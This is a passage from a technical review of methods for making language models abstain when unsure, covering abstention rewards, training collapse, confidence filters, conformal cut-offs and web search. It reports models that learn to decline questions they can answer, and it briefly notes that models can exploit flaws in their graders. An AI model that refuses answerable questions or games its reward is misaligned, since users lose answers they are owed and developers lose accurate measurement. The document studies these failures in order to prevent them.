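The first row makes sense, because picking one of four options at random is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never gives a higher expected reward than guessing. In the later rows, Qwen gradually left more questions unanswered, while Granite went from 7% unanswered to 78% in one step, and then to 100%. The test was small, so each figure could be off by up to ten points, but Granite's jump is far larger than that.

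Granite had the opposite problem on MATH, where only 0.03% of its replies before training were "I don't know". With eight replies per question, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention, so the algorithm had very few to reward. After training at r = −0.25, Granite still never abstained. It did so only after the supervised step described earlier, which also caused it to lose many correct answers.

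Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, found the same split between models. They trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for abstaining. Qwen3-8B, which got about 75% right on their tests before training, almost never abstained at any of the three settings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got about 19% right, abstained on every problem when the reward for abstaining was 0.5 or 0.8.

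They trace this to the group average. Suppose that abstaining earns 0.8. In a group with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.85, so the abstention becomes less likely. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the average is 0.1, so the abstention becomes much more likely. But the algorithm is working correctly on both questions. The first has about an 86% chance of a right answer, which is above the 80% threshold. The problem is that what the model learned on some questions carried over to others. Qwen answered nearly every question in Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, although it got only 48% of them right.

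Their remedy computes the rewards of right and wrong answers separately from those of abstentions. An abstention gets a share of a right answer's credit, and the share depends on the group. With four right answers, three wrong and one abstention, the share is 0.59. With one right, one wrong and six abstentions, it is −0.34, which pushes the model back towards answering. In their tests, the remedy raised accuracy when answering from 19% to 28% for Llama and from 75% to 80% for Qwen. But the formula has no error penalty, so a developer can't use it to set a chosen threshold. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to factual questions, 32% of the answers were wrong on average, compared with 25% for the filter based on disagreement at the same answer rates.

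### How training collapses into abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* why learning to abstain on some questions spreads to others, and why a model may not recover from it. They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a switch that the model sets to "answer" with probability P. If every question had its own switch, training would set each one correctly. In a real model, many questions share the same parameters, so lowering the answer rate on one question lowers it on others.

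Their simulation has equal numbers of two kinds of question, one that the model gets right 90% of the time and one that it gets right 20% of the time. With L = 4.5, the model gains 0.45 on average by answering an easy question and loses 3.4 by answering a hard one. It can't fully tell the two kinds apart, so the much larger loss lowers its answer rate on both. With L = 1, it gains 0.8 on an easy question and loses 0.6 on a hard one. Answering every question then gives a positive average reward, and the answer rate does not collapse. The answer rate therefore collapses only if the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below the confidence threshold.

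Once the answer rate is low, the force that could raise it disappears. The push that the reward gives to the switch is

P(1 − P) × (average reward for answering)

If P is the probability that the model answers, P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50%, about 0.01 when P is 1%, and 0.0001 when P is 0.01%. Learning slows as P approaches zero because the model learns only from replies it produces. If it almost never answers, it almost never gets the reward for being right, even on questions it would get right every time.

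Developers usually guard against this kind of drift by adding a penalty, based on a measure called KL divergence, that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull on the switch contains the same factor, P(1 − P), so it fades along with the reward's pull. The total penalty for abstaining on everything is also small. For a model that originally answered 90% of questions, it is 2.3, which developers typically multiply by between 0.001 and 0.05, giving at most 0.12 points per question. If 40% of this model's answers were right, it was losing 0.18 points per question at L = 1, so abstaining on everything scores better even with the largest of these multipliers.

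The usual training curve appears to show steady improvement, because average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering.

The explanation fits all eight of Jha and colleagues' runs. Before training, Granite got 47% of the medical questions right, which is above the thresholds of 25% and 37.5% and below those of 50% and 65%. It collapsed, wholly or mostly, only at the two higher thresholds. Qwen got 67.5% right, above all four thresholds, and never collapsed. But average accuracy below the threshold doesn't guarantee collapse. On MATH, Reinforced Hesitation's model was right 89% of the time without a penalty and needed to be 91% sure to justify answering at L = 10, yet it still answered two-thirds of the problems.

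GRPO adds a further fault because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose that eight replies contain seven abstentions and one wrong answer, with L = 9. The average reward is −1.125 and the standard deviation is 2.98, so the wrong answer gets (−9 + 1.125)/2.98, or −2.65. It gets the same −2.65 with L = 1, and a right answer in its place would get +2.65 under either penalty. When answers are this rare, GRPO therefore trains the model as if L were 1 and encourages it to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, whatever threshold the developer chose. Many of the few questions it still answers can then be ones it should decline.

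### The experiments on live models

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using trivia questions mixed so that answering everything would lose points. The model had to begin with one of two words, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read P directly. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that flaw in GRPO couldn't have caused the collapse.

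One experiment tracked 500 questions that the smaller model could answer well. Its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept its knowledge but stopped using it. In a matched control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 100%. By the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient (the signal that determines which way training adjusts the model) was zero, compared with 108 in the control.

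The 7B model started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when abstention was allowed. It still collapsed into almost always abstaining by step 10, and its chance of answering stayed around 0.01% for some 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it began answering again, and its median chance of answering returned to 100%. The average reached only 65%, so it was probably still refusing about a third of these questions. This was a single run, and the smaller model never recovered in 8,000 steps. Che and colleagues' theory predicts that recovery is possible but can take extremely long.

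These runs show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it will. Che and colleagues built the mixture to trigger it, used models from one family, and tested a choice between two words, which is simpler than an ordinary refusal. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the collapse because its average accuracy on its training questions was probably above 50%, and because L = 1 leaves GRPO nothing to erase. The accuracy explanation fits the runs with documents better than the runs where the models answered from memory. In the latter, even the version trained to maximise right answers got only 43% of CRAG's test questions right with Llama and 35% with Qwen, yet neither TruthRL model collapsed.

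### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

2 × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (outcome − c)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. A developer then shows an answer only if c is above the confidence threshold. Since every reply contains an answer, the model always receives a signal about whether it was right, and the developer can change L without retraining.

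The reward formula needs a term for being right as well as one for confidence. With the confidence term alone, a model that honestly reports a 30% chance of being right would score 0.79 on average, and one that honestly reports a 10% chance would score 0.91. A model could therefore raise its score by getting worse at hard questions and reporting lower confidence. Adding 2 points for each right answer changes the averages to 1.39 and 1.11, so the model more likely to be right scores higher.

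In the simulation, with a strong internal signal of confidence, the best possible policy answered 47% of the questions. The model trained to abstain answered none, while the one trained to report confidence answered 44% and got 97% of the best score. In the live runs, the 1.5B model's answer rate rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The single 7B run ended with an answer rate of 98% and an accuracy of 94%.

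In those live runs, a small added component read the model's confidence from its internal state. Che and colleagues haven't tested confidence that the model states in words. Mohamadi and colleagues did compare their method, Reinforced Hesitation, on MATH with a model trained to state its confidence. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher at every penalty above zero. Reporting confidence is therefore the safer design where collapse is likely, but there is no good evidence that it outperforms successful penalty training.

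Che and colleagues also considered changing the safeguard by measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction. This would make the penalty for complete abstention infinite, so the model would always keep answering some questions. They derived this result but did not test it on a language model. Discarding groups in which all replies get the same reward, a common way to speed up training, doesn't prevent the collapse. The model collapses in fewer steps, but each step uses more replies.

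### Why the answer rate is hard to choose

Even without a collapse, the reward may give little control over how often the model answers. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three values of r. The table gives the share of questions each model answered.

| Model and questions | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 73.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 51.7% | 50.6% | 47.0% |
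| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 79.1% | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 38.2% | 43.4% | 45.5% |

The threshold rises from 25% to 75% across the columns, but the answer rate changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. Llama answered more of these questions as the reward for abstaining rose.

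The error rates rule out the possibility that every threshold led to the same decisions because the model was nearly certain or nearly clueless about each question. At r = 0.5, Qwen2.5 should have answered only when it had at least a 75% chance of being right, but only 62% of its answers on Natural Questions were right.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 with values of r from −1 upwards. At −1, where abstaining is penalized as much as an error, it answered nearly everything. At −0.9, it should have declined only questions it had less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. Instead, its answer rate dropped abruptly and changed little between −0.9 and 0.

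In other experiments, the reward had more control over how often models abstained. The unanswered share in Wei and colleagues' own test with documents went from 15% to 24% to 34% over the same three rewards, and in the MATH models trained by Mohamadi and colleagues it ranged from 0% to 34%. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which might explain why their penalties had more effect, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues used ordinary GRPO. Jha and colleagues, who also used ordinary GRPO, found both weak and strong control with Granite. After training on relabelled examples, it left 4–8% of medical questions unanswered at every r from −0.5 to 0.1, but on MATH its unanswered share went from 5% to 98% as r rose from −0.95 to 0.25.

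Changing the answer rate after training is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which prompts made little difference to how often a trained model answered. A confidence filter can withhold more of the model's answers, but it can't recover answers the model declined to give. A developer who needs a higher answer rate therefore has to retrain the model, and even that may not raise the rate enough.

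### What to monitor during training

Before training, the developer should first measure the model's accuracy on the training questions when it answers all of them, and compare this with the threshold. If the accuracy is 40% and L is 1, answering loses an average of 0.2 points per question and collapse is possible. Adding easier questions or giving the model documents would raise the accuracy, and starting with a lower penalty would lower the threshold.

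Developers should track more than average reward during training. They should repeat the held-out test described for supervised fine-tuning throughout the run, adding questions that the original model usually got wrong. They should also periodically remove the option to abstain and measure accuracy on the questions that the model has started to decline. The table lists what each failure looks like.

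| Failure | What the measurements show |
|---|---|
| Guessing | Unanswered share falls to about zero while right answers and errors both rise |
| Abstention never tried | Unanswered share is near zero from the start, and hardly any group contains an abstention |
| Collapse | Average reward rises to zero and stays there, known questions go unanswered, forced answers are still right, and the reward gradient is near zero |
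| Lost knowledge | Forced answers to questions the model used to know become wrong |
| No control over answer rate | Models trained with different penalties answer about the same share |

A model can learn to exploit flaws in the grader that sets its rewards, so the grader also needs checking. Zhang and colleagues graded replies with one language model in training and a different one in testing. Wei and colleagues regraded TruthRL's test replies with three language models, and its score stayed between 36 and 40.

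A temporary rise in abstention is hard to tell from collapse at first. On the logic puzzles, the L = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy ones at step 80 but only about 10% by step 300, while still abstaining on nearly all the hard ones. Che and colleagues' 7B model took more than 6,000 steps to recover. If the abstention rate on easy questions isn't falling after a few hundred steps and the reward gradient has vanished, returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the penalty is probably better than waiting.

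## Withholding unreliable answers without retraining

A developer can also make a system abstain without changing the model. The model drafts an answer to every question, a separate step gives the draft a confidence score, and the system shows the draft only if the score is above a cut-off. Otherwise it replies "I don't know". Researchers call this selective answering.

Selective answering lets the developer change the answer rate at any time by moving the cut-off, whereas a model trained to abstain has an answer rate that is hard to change afterwards. One model can therefore serve a trivia app with a low cut-off and a hospital with a high one. But selective answering doesn't improve the drafts, and it works only as well as the score separates right drafts from wrong ones. The developer also has to choose the cut-off. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction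 in Language Models* (2026) treats this choice as the central problem, aiming to answer as many questions as possible within a limit on errors.

### Scores from a single draft

The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, which it has already calculated. Zhang and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the tokens in the final answer and leave out the chain of thought. However, this average measures how probable a wording is, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris", which makes each look less certain than the answer is.

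Another score, P(True), is the model's estimate of the probability that its draft is true. A new prompt gives the model the question and the draft and asks whether the draft is true. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. This takes one extra call, which is short because the model produces only one word.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares this kind of self-check with the average log-probability. When Qwen-7B answered only the 80% of questions with the highest confidence scores, the self-check cut the share of wrong answers from 36.9% to 27.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it cut the share only from 44.4% to 39.5%. Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them lowered the TruthfulQA share to 37.5%, without a second call to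 the model. A model that gives a misconception as its answer will probably also accept it when it checks.

More elaborate self-checks require more model calls. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) used three calls per question to have models list the information a question requires, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average was at least 0.9. Across eleven models on TruthfulQA, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, but right answers fell from about 87% to 79%. The method lost about two right answers for each error it removed, and about 69% of abstentions were on questions the models had previously got right. These results are weak evidence because eight of the eleven models, including Mistral 7B and the far stronger GPT-5.5, had nearly identical scores before the method was applied, which is hard to explain.

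A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of the draft to predict whether the draft is right. The developer has to fit it to drafts already marked right or wrong, and needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't provide. Once fitted, the probe adds almost no computation.

### Agreement between repeated answers

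When a model is asked the same question repeatedly, its answers should stay the same if it knows the fact and will often vary if it is guessing. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model answers each question ten more times with some randomness. A language model then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other. A group containing a share p of the answers contributes −p ln p to the score, which is the sum over all groups.

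Suppose the model gives someone's birthplace as Leeds six times, York three times and Hull once. The entropy is about 0.90, compared with 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The system withholds the draft when the entropy is too high. Because the score describes the question and not the draft, the system would treat a draft of "Hull" the same as a draft of "Leeds".

This method requires ten extra answers per question plus the comparisons between them, which is a lot of computation for a reasoning model with long chains of thought. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar but less demanding consistency check on four frontier models, using two answers and one comparison.

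Zhang and colleagues compared the scores at the same answer rate as TruthRL, the model trained with rewards to abstain. The table shows the share of withheld drafts that were wrong. The last column averages the results for three models, each tested on three sets of factual questions.

| Who decides | Extra computation per question | Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | None | 44% | 59% |
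| P(True) | One short call | 75% | 75% |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers and comparisons | 87% | 85% |
| TruthRL | None, after training | 86% | 84% |

Qwen2.5 gets about 40% of TriviaQA questions wrong when it answers them all, so withholding answers at random would leave the error rate in the third column at about 40%. The log-probability filter did hardly better, while semantic entropy worked as well as the model trained to abstain. With a probe, an average of 31.5% of the answers let through were wrong, about the same as the 31.3% with semantic entropy.

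### A cut-off with a guarantee

Conformal prediction methods use questions with known answers to set a cut-off, and give statistical guarantees about new questions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to Google's Gemini Pro. The model answers each question several times and judges which answers match. The system takes the answer with the most matches as its draft and uses the number of matches as the score.

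The developer runs this on n questions with known answers and counts, for each possible cut-off, the wrong answers E that the system would have shown. The rule is to pick the lowest cut-off that satisfies

(E + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest error rate the developer will accept. With 500 questions and a limit of 5%, the system may show at most 24 wrong answers, since 25/501 is just under 5%. The added 1 stands for the next question, which the rule treats as if the system will get it wrong. If that question comes from the same source as the other 500, it is equally likely to be any of the 501, so its chance of a wrong answer is at most 5%. Fewer than 19 questions can't support a 5% limit at all, because 1/(n + 1) is then already above it.

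The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a system that never answers satisfies it. If the cut-off lets through only 10% of the drafts, half of those could be wrong and the error rate would still be 5%. The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of 500 questions the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too low. A standard confidence interval would protect against unlucky sets 95% of the time, but with 500 questions its safety margin is about 5.5 points, which is more than the 5% limit itself. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 15,000 questions.

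The cut-off only has to be set once, but the score must be computed for every reply. With ten answers, comparing every pair takes 45 model calls on top of generating the answers. Comparing each answer with all the others in a single prompt reduces this to ten calls, and checking only the main draft against the others reduces it further. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that the error rate stayed within the limit on their test sets. Their score led to much less abstention than log-probabilities on a test set with long answers, and about the same amount on TriviaQA.

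### Where trained abstention gains its advantage

With Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, TruthRL and the semantic entropy filter both answered 72.7% of the questions, but TruthRL got 16.2% of its answers wrong and the filter got 22.1% wrong. Zhang and colleagues' formula splits this 5.9-point gap exactly into the parts due to answers and to abstentions. Training corrected enough answers to lower TruthRL's error rate by 6.1 points, while its slightly worse abstentions raised it by 0.2 points.

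If the advantage comes from answering better, a developer could train for that alone and leave abstention to a filter. Zhang and colleagues tested this two-stage method, called TAPS. First, reinforcement learning scores a right answer 1 and anything else −1, so the model always tries to answer. Then a confidence score and a cut-off decide which answers to show. The table gives the average share of answers that were wrong, with the filters taking their confidence scores from a probe. Within each row, all the methods answered the same share of questions.

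| Method trained to abstain | Its own answers | Filter, original model | Filter after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled examples (*R-Tuning*) | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

The plain filter beat two of the three methods without any training of the model. TruthRL beat the plain filter by more than four points but lost narrowly to TAPS. Against three versions of TruthRL that used different rewards for abstaining, TAPS averaged 1.5 points fewer errors and won 17 of 27 comparisons.

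That narrow lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. TAPS was ahead by 5 points on that model, and TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 on the other two. So TAPS makes roughly as few errors as the best abstention training, and its clearer advantage is that the developer can still move the cut-off.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination of model and questions, but in the Llama model it made log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy noticeably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probe remained effective because the researchers refitted it after training. Developers who train a model further will therefore probably need to refit an old filter.

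Adding a filter to the TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B sometimes beat TAPS, but only at low answer rates.

All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each was trained and tested on the same kind of short factual question. The comparison also sets each cut-off on the test itself, by taking the highest-scoring answers until the answer rates match. This is a fair way to compare rankings, but a developer has to fix the cut-off before seeing the questions.

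### A learned selector with a preset cut-off

Terven and colleagues did fix the cut-offs beforehand, in a comparison published the same month. They used one model, Qwen3-14B, with confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. Their basic filter was P(True), corrected on 500 TriviaQA questions so that a score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of being right. Their learned selector was a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 draft answers to predict whether each was right, then corrected the same way.

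| Method, TriviaQA | Answer rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), uncorrected | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| P(True), corrected | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Learned selector, corrected | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Best reinforcement learning run type | 27.6% | 22.1% |

Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector answered 1.5 times as many questions as the corrected filter, with fewer errors among its answers. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the corrected filter let through only 2 of 2,000 drafts. Fitting a simple correction to P(True) with the same 8,000 labelled drafts brought no gain, so the improvement came from rereading the question and draft, not from the labels alone. The selector also needed far less computing. Its three training runs took 1.9 hours, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours.

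In both comparisons, a separate component trained to spot wrong answers did at least as well as teaching the model to abstain, and P(True) left much room for improvement. Reinforcement learning clearly beat a plain filter when Zhang and colleagues used TruthRL, but it gave no reliable gain for Terven and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is scale. TruthRL trained for eight passes over 5,000 or 10,000 questions, while Terven and colleagues' runs used 504 questions each. Terven and colleagues also didn't train their model for accuracy, so their results can't confirm that TAPS works.

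### How models decide to answer

A filter is necessary only because the model often answers when it shouldn't. Anthropic researchers examined the inner workings of a Claude model and found that a "cannot answer" response is on by default and that a familiar name switches it off. An invented name leaves the default on, so the model declines. Hallucination is a risk when a name is familiar but the model has little information about it, because familiarity switches off the default without supplying an answer.

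Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half the questions were unanswerable, for example because the accompanying passage lacked the answer. The researchers looked at the scores a model gives to every possible next token just before it writes its first word. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and subtracted it from the highest score among all the others. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

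To find the parts responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to each of the models' components, which are attention heads and feed-forward layers. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. The components whose gates resisted this pressure, a median of 5% of each model, mattered to the decision. Those that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining come later, often too late or too weakly to reverse the decision.

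Amplifying the abstaining components by up to three times cut the models' answer rate on unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised their abstention rate on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The two changes were almost equal, so steering mostly made the models more cautious and did little to improve their judgement.

Beyond that, more amplification stopped helping. At 1,000 times the normal strength, the models still answered a substantial share of the unanswerable questions, almost the same share as at 100 times. Part of the reason is that these models rescale their internal state to a standard size between steps. Suppose the abstaining components contribute 1 unit and everything else contributes 10. At 100 times the strength they contribute about 91% of the total, and at 1,000 times about 99%. After rescaling, the two states are nearly the same, so the extra amplification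 has little effect. Both states point mostly in the direction these components push, which isn't enough to make the model abstain every time. Amplifying the answering components tenfold, by contrast, nearly eliminated abstention on answerable questions.

Training a small classifier on the components' activity worked better than amplifying them. The classifier chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves. It reduced wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 12.7%, and wrongly answered ones from 29.6% to about 25%, so most of the gain came from answering more of the questions that had answers. HaMI, an existing detector that uses the model's whole internal state, was right about 79% of the time, so locating the circuit added only about two percentage points.

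The same tests show that a score can be good on one kind of question and nearly useless on another. Semantic entropy had an average discrimination of 0.53 in these tests, barely above chance, though it was among the best scores for factual recall. It can miss a detail that the model invents every time it reads an incomplete passage. Nguyen and colleagues studied only whether a question was answerable, so their circuit may not explain why a model gives a wrong birthday for a real person.

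### Confident, repeated errors

Filters are weakest when a model is wrong in the same way every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 15 extra times and called an error self-consistent if every reply had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They measured how well different scores separated right answers from these errors and from errors that varied between attempts. The table shows the range of results across four models and two sets of questions.

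| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition here, since the researchers selected only errors that the model repeats consistently. The declines for P(True) and the probe are more informative because neither method depends on repeated answers. They suggest that the model's internal state contains less evidence of these errors.

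Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that vary between answers became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. An agreement check will therefore miss a larger share of a larger model's errors.

Such errors can also defeat a conformal cut-off. If a model gives unanimous wrong answers to 6% of questions, every cut-off that lets unanimous answers through has an error rate of at least 6%. The only cut-off that meets a 5% limit withholds every answer.

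A second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answer, fitted a probe to the second model's internal state, and combined the two probes' scores. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of science questions, this raised discrimination on self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88 when the second model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and to 0.85 when it was a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The second model reads each answer once, which takes far less computation than generating ten extra answers. This method won't catch misconceptions that both models learned from similar text.

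### When the questions change

Both a corrected score and a conformal guarantee assume that new questions resemble those the developer used to set the cut-off. Terven and colleagues set their cut-offs on TriviaQA and then used them unchanged on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. With the cut-off meant to ensure that at least 65% of the selector's answers were right, only 54% were. With the 85% cut-off, only 66% were.

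The selector still ranked the new drafts fairly well, with a discrimination of 0.79 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA. Most of the failure therefore came from miscalibration, because a score that corresponded to an 85% chance of being right on TriviaQA corresponded to a much lower chance on Natural Questions. Some apparent errors were also grading mistakes. The test accepted only exact matches with listed answers, and a reviewer who checked 75 of the Natural Questions replies found 19 correct ones that the test had marked wrong. Correcting those grades brought the selector's overall score close to that of a system that never answers, but not above it.

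The practical remedy is to mark the system's answers to a sample of real users' questions by hand, use the results to reset the cut-off, and repeat this whenever the topics change or the model is updated. The sample should include answers the system withheld, because marking only the answers it showed can show that the cut-off is too low but not that it is too high.

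## Cutting errors without leaving questions unanswered

A filter removes wrong answers by withholding them, but it also withholds some right ones. A system avoids this loss if it can correct its wrong answers instead. That takes more knowledge, which can come from a better model or from letting the model look things up.

### Better models and web search

*HalluHard* (2026) tested both with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three replies. In law, research and medicine, the tested model has to cite a source for its factual statements.

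The researchers ran 100 conversations in each of those three subjects and sampled up to five claims from every reply. An automated judge searched the web for each cited source and checked whether it existed as cited and supported the claim. The hallucination rate for these subjects is the share of claims that failed. For programming, it is the share of replies with at least one wrong installation step, import or function call, so the averages below mix two kinds of rate.

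| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 71.8% | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 58.8% | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
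| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Better models made fewer errors. The average fell by 13 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. The smallest GPT-5 model, at 85.1%, did much worse than the full-sized one. These results are from February 2026, before the release of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current models may do better.

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5, and almost all of the drop came from research and medicine. With search, Opus 4.5's rate in programming and GPT-5.2's rate in law rose slightly, but both rises are small enough to be due to chance.

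These rates are higher than the share of false claims. The judge fails a claim if the source supports only part of it, or if the citation gives the wrong year, even when the claim is true. But a claim passes if a technical fault stops the judge from opening the source.

On the research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims whose citations matched no real source from 38.6% to 7.0%. Its total hallucination rate with search was 29.6%, so about 23% of its claims cited a real source that didn't support them. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search cut the share of claims whose citations matched no real source from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share citing a real source that didn't support them hardly changed, from about 47% to 46%.

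One likely cause is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so a model may cite the right paper after seeing little more than its title and summary. The researchers also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages while GPT found more research papers, which probably explains part of the gap. If so, some of Claude's advantage comes from citing sources that are easier to read, and a specialist might not want those sources.

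This changes how much checking the user has to do, as well as the error rate. A user can quickly find out that an invented paper doesn't exist by searching for it, but has to read a real paper to find out that it doesn't support a claim. By the earlier reasoning about unnoticed errors, a wrong claim with a working link may deserve a higher error penalty than one with no link.

Search looks more helpful on short questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores on a Google benchmark that tests models from memory and with search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two parts use different questions, so these scores don't show exactly how much search adds. But the gap between the best and worst of these models was 46 points from memory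 and 11 with search, which suggests that a model's memory matters much less once it can search. Even with search, at least 16% of each model's replies were not correct.

### Why models guess about obscure subjects

Running a search for every question is slow and costs money, so a system may search only when the model seems unlikely to answer correctly without it. This depends on the model detecting gaps in its knowledge, which models do less reliably for real but obscure subjects than for invented ones.

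*HalluHard* tested this with 350 short questions. Some asked about real but little-known things, such as the dimensions of a painting from a local gallery or the identifier of a paper with six citations. Others used the same wording to ask about paintings and papers that don't exist. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more wrong answers about the real ones.

The researchers suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while a real one often leaves a faint trace, so the model recognises the subject without having learned the fact. A guess about a real painting may also be right, which gives the model the usual incentive to guess. The researchers didn't examine any training data, so this remains a hypothesis, but it agrees with Anthropic's finding that a familiar name switches off a Claude model's default of declining to answer.

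A system that searches only when the model would otherwise abstain would therefore look up many invented subjects and skip many obscure ones. Searching by default for details such as citations, dates and measurements is safer, however sure the model seems. Reasoning may help some models decide when to abstain. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure subjects, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with reasoning.

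Suppose the imaginary model answers from memory only when it is at least 75% sure. Of its 1,000 questions, it gets 445 right and 55 wrong and leaves 500 unanswered. If it then searches for those 500 and gets 80% of them right, it answers all 1,000 questions, with 845 right and 155 wrong. Answering them all from memory would give 625 right and 375 wrong, so the 500 searches cut errors by more than half without lowering the answer rate.

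After a search, the system still has to choose between answering and abstaining. At L = 9 the confidence threshold is 90%, so it should withhold an answer that has only an 80% chance of being right. Search makes answers more likely to be right, which makes the tradeoff much less severe but removes it only where the search settles the question.

### Leaving out doubtful claims

A model writing a long reply makes many claims, so it can leave out the doubtful ones and still answer the question. It can't do this with a short factual question, which has only one answer to give or withhold.

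Suppose a model writing a biography could include ten facts that it has a 95% chance of getting right and five that it has a 40% chance of getting right. If it includes all fifteen, on average 11.5 claims will be right and 3.5 (23%) will be wrong. If it includes only the first ten, on average 9.5 will be right and 0.5 (5%) will be wrong. The answer rate is 100% in both cases, but the shorter biography gives up two right claims to avoid three errors. Chow's rule applies to each claim as if it were a separate question, so the model should leave out the five doubtful facts if L is above about 0.67.

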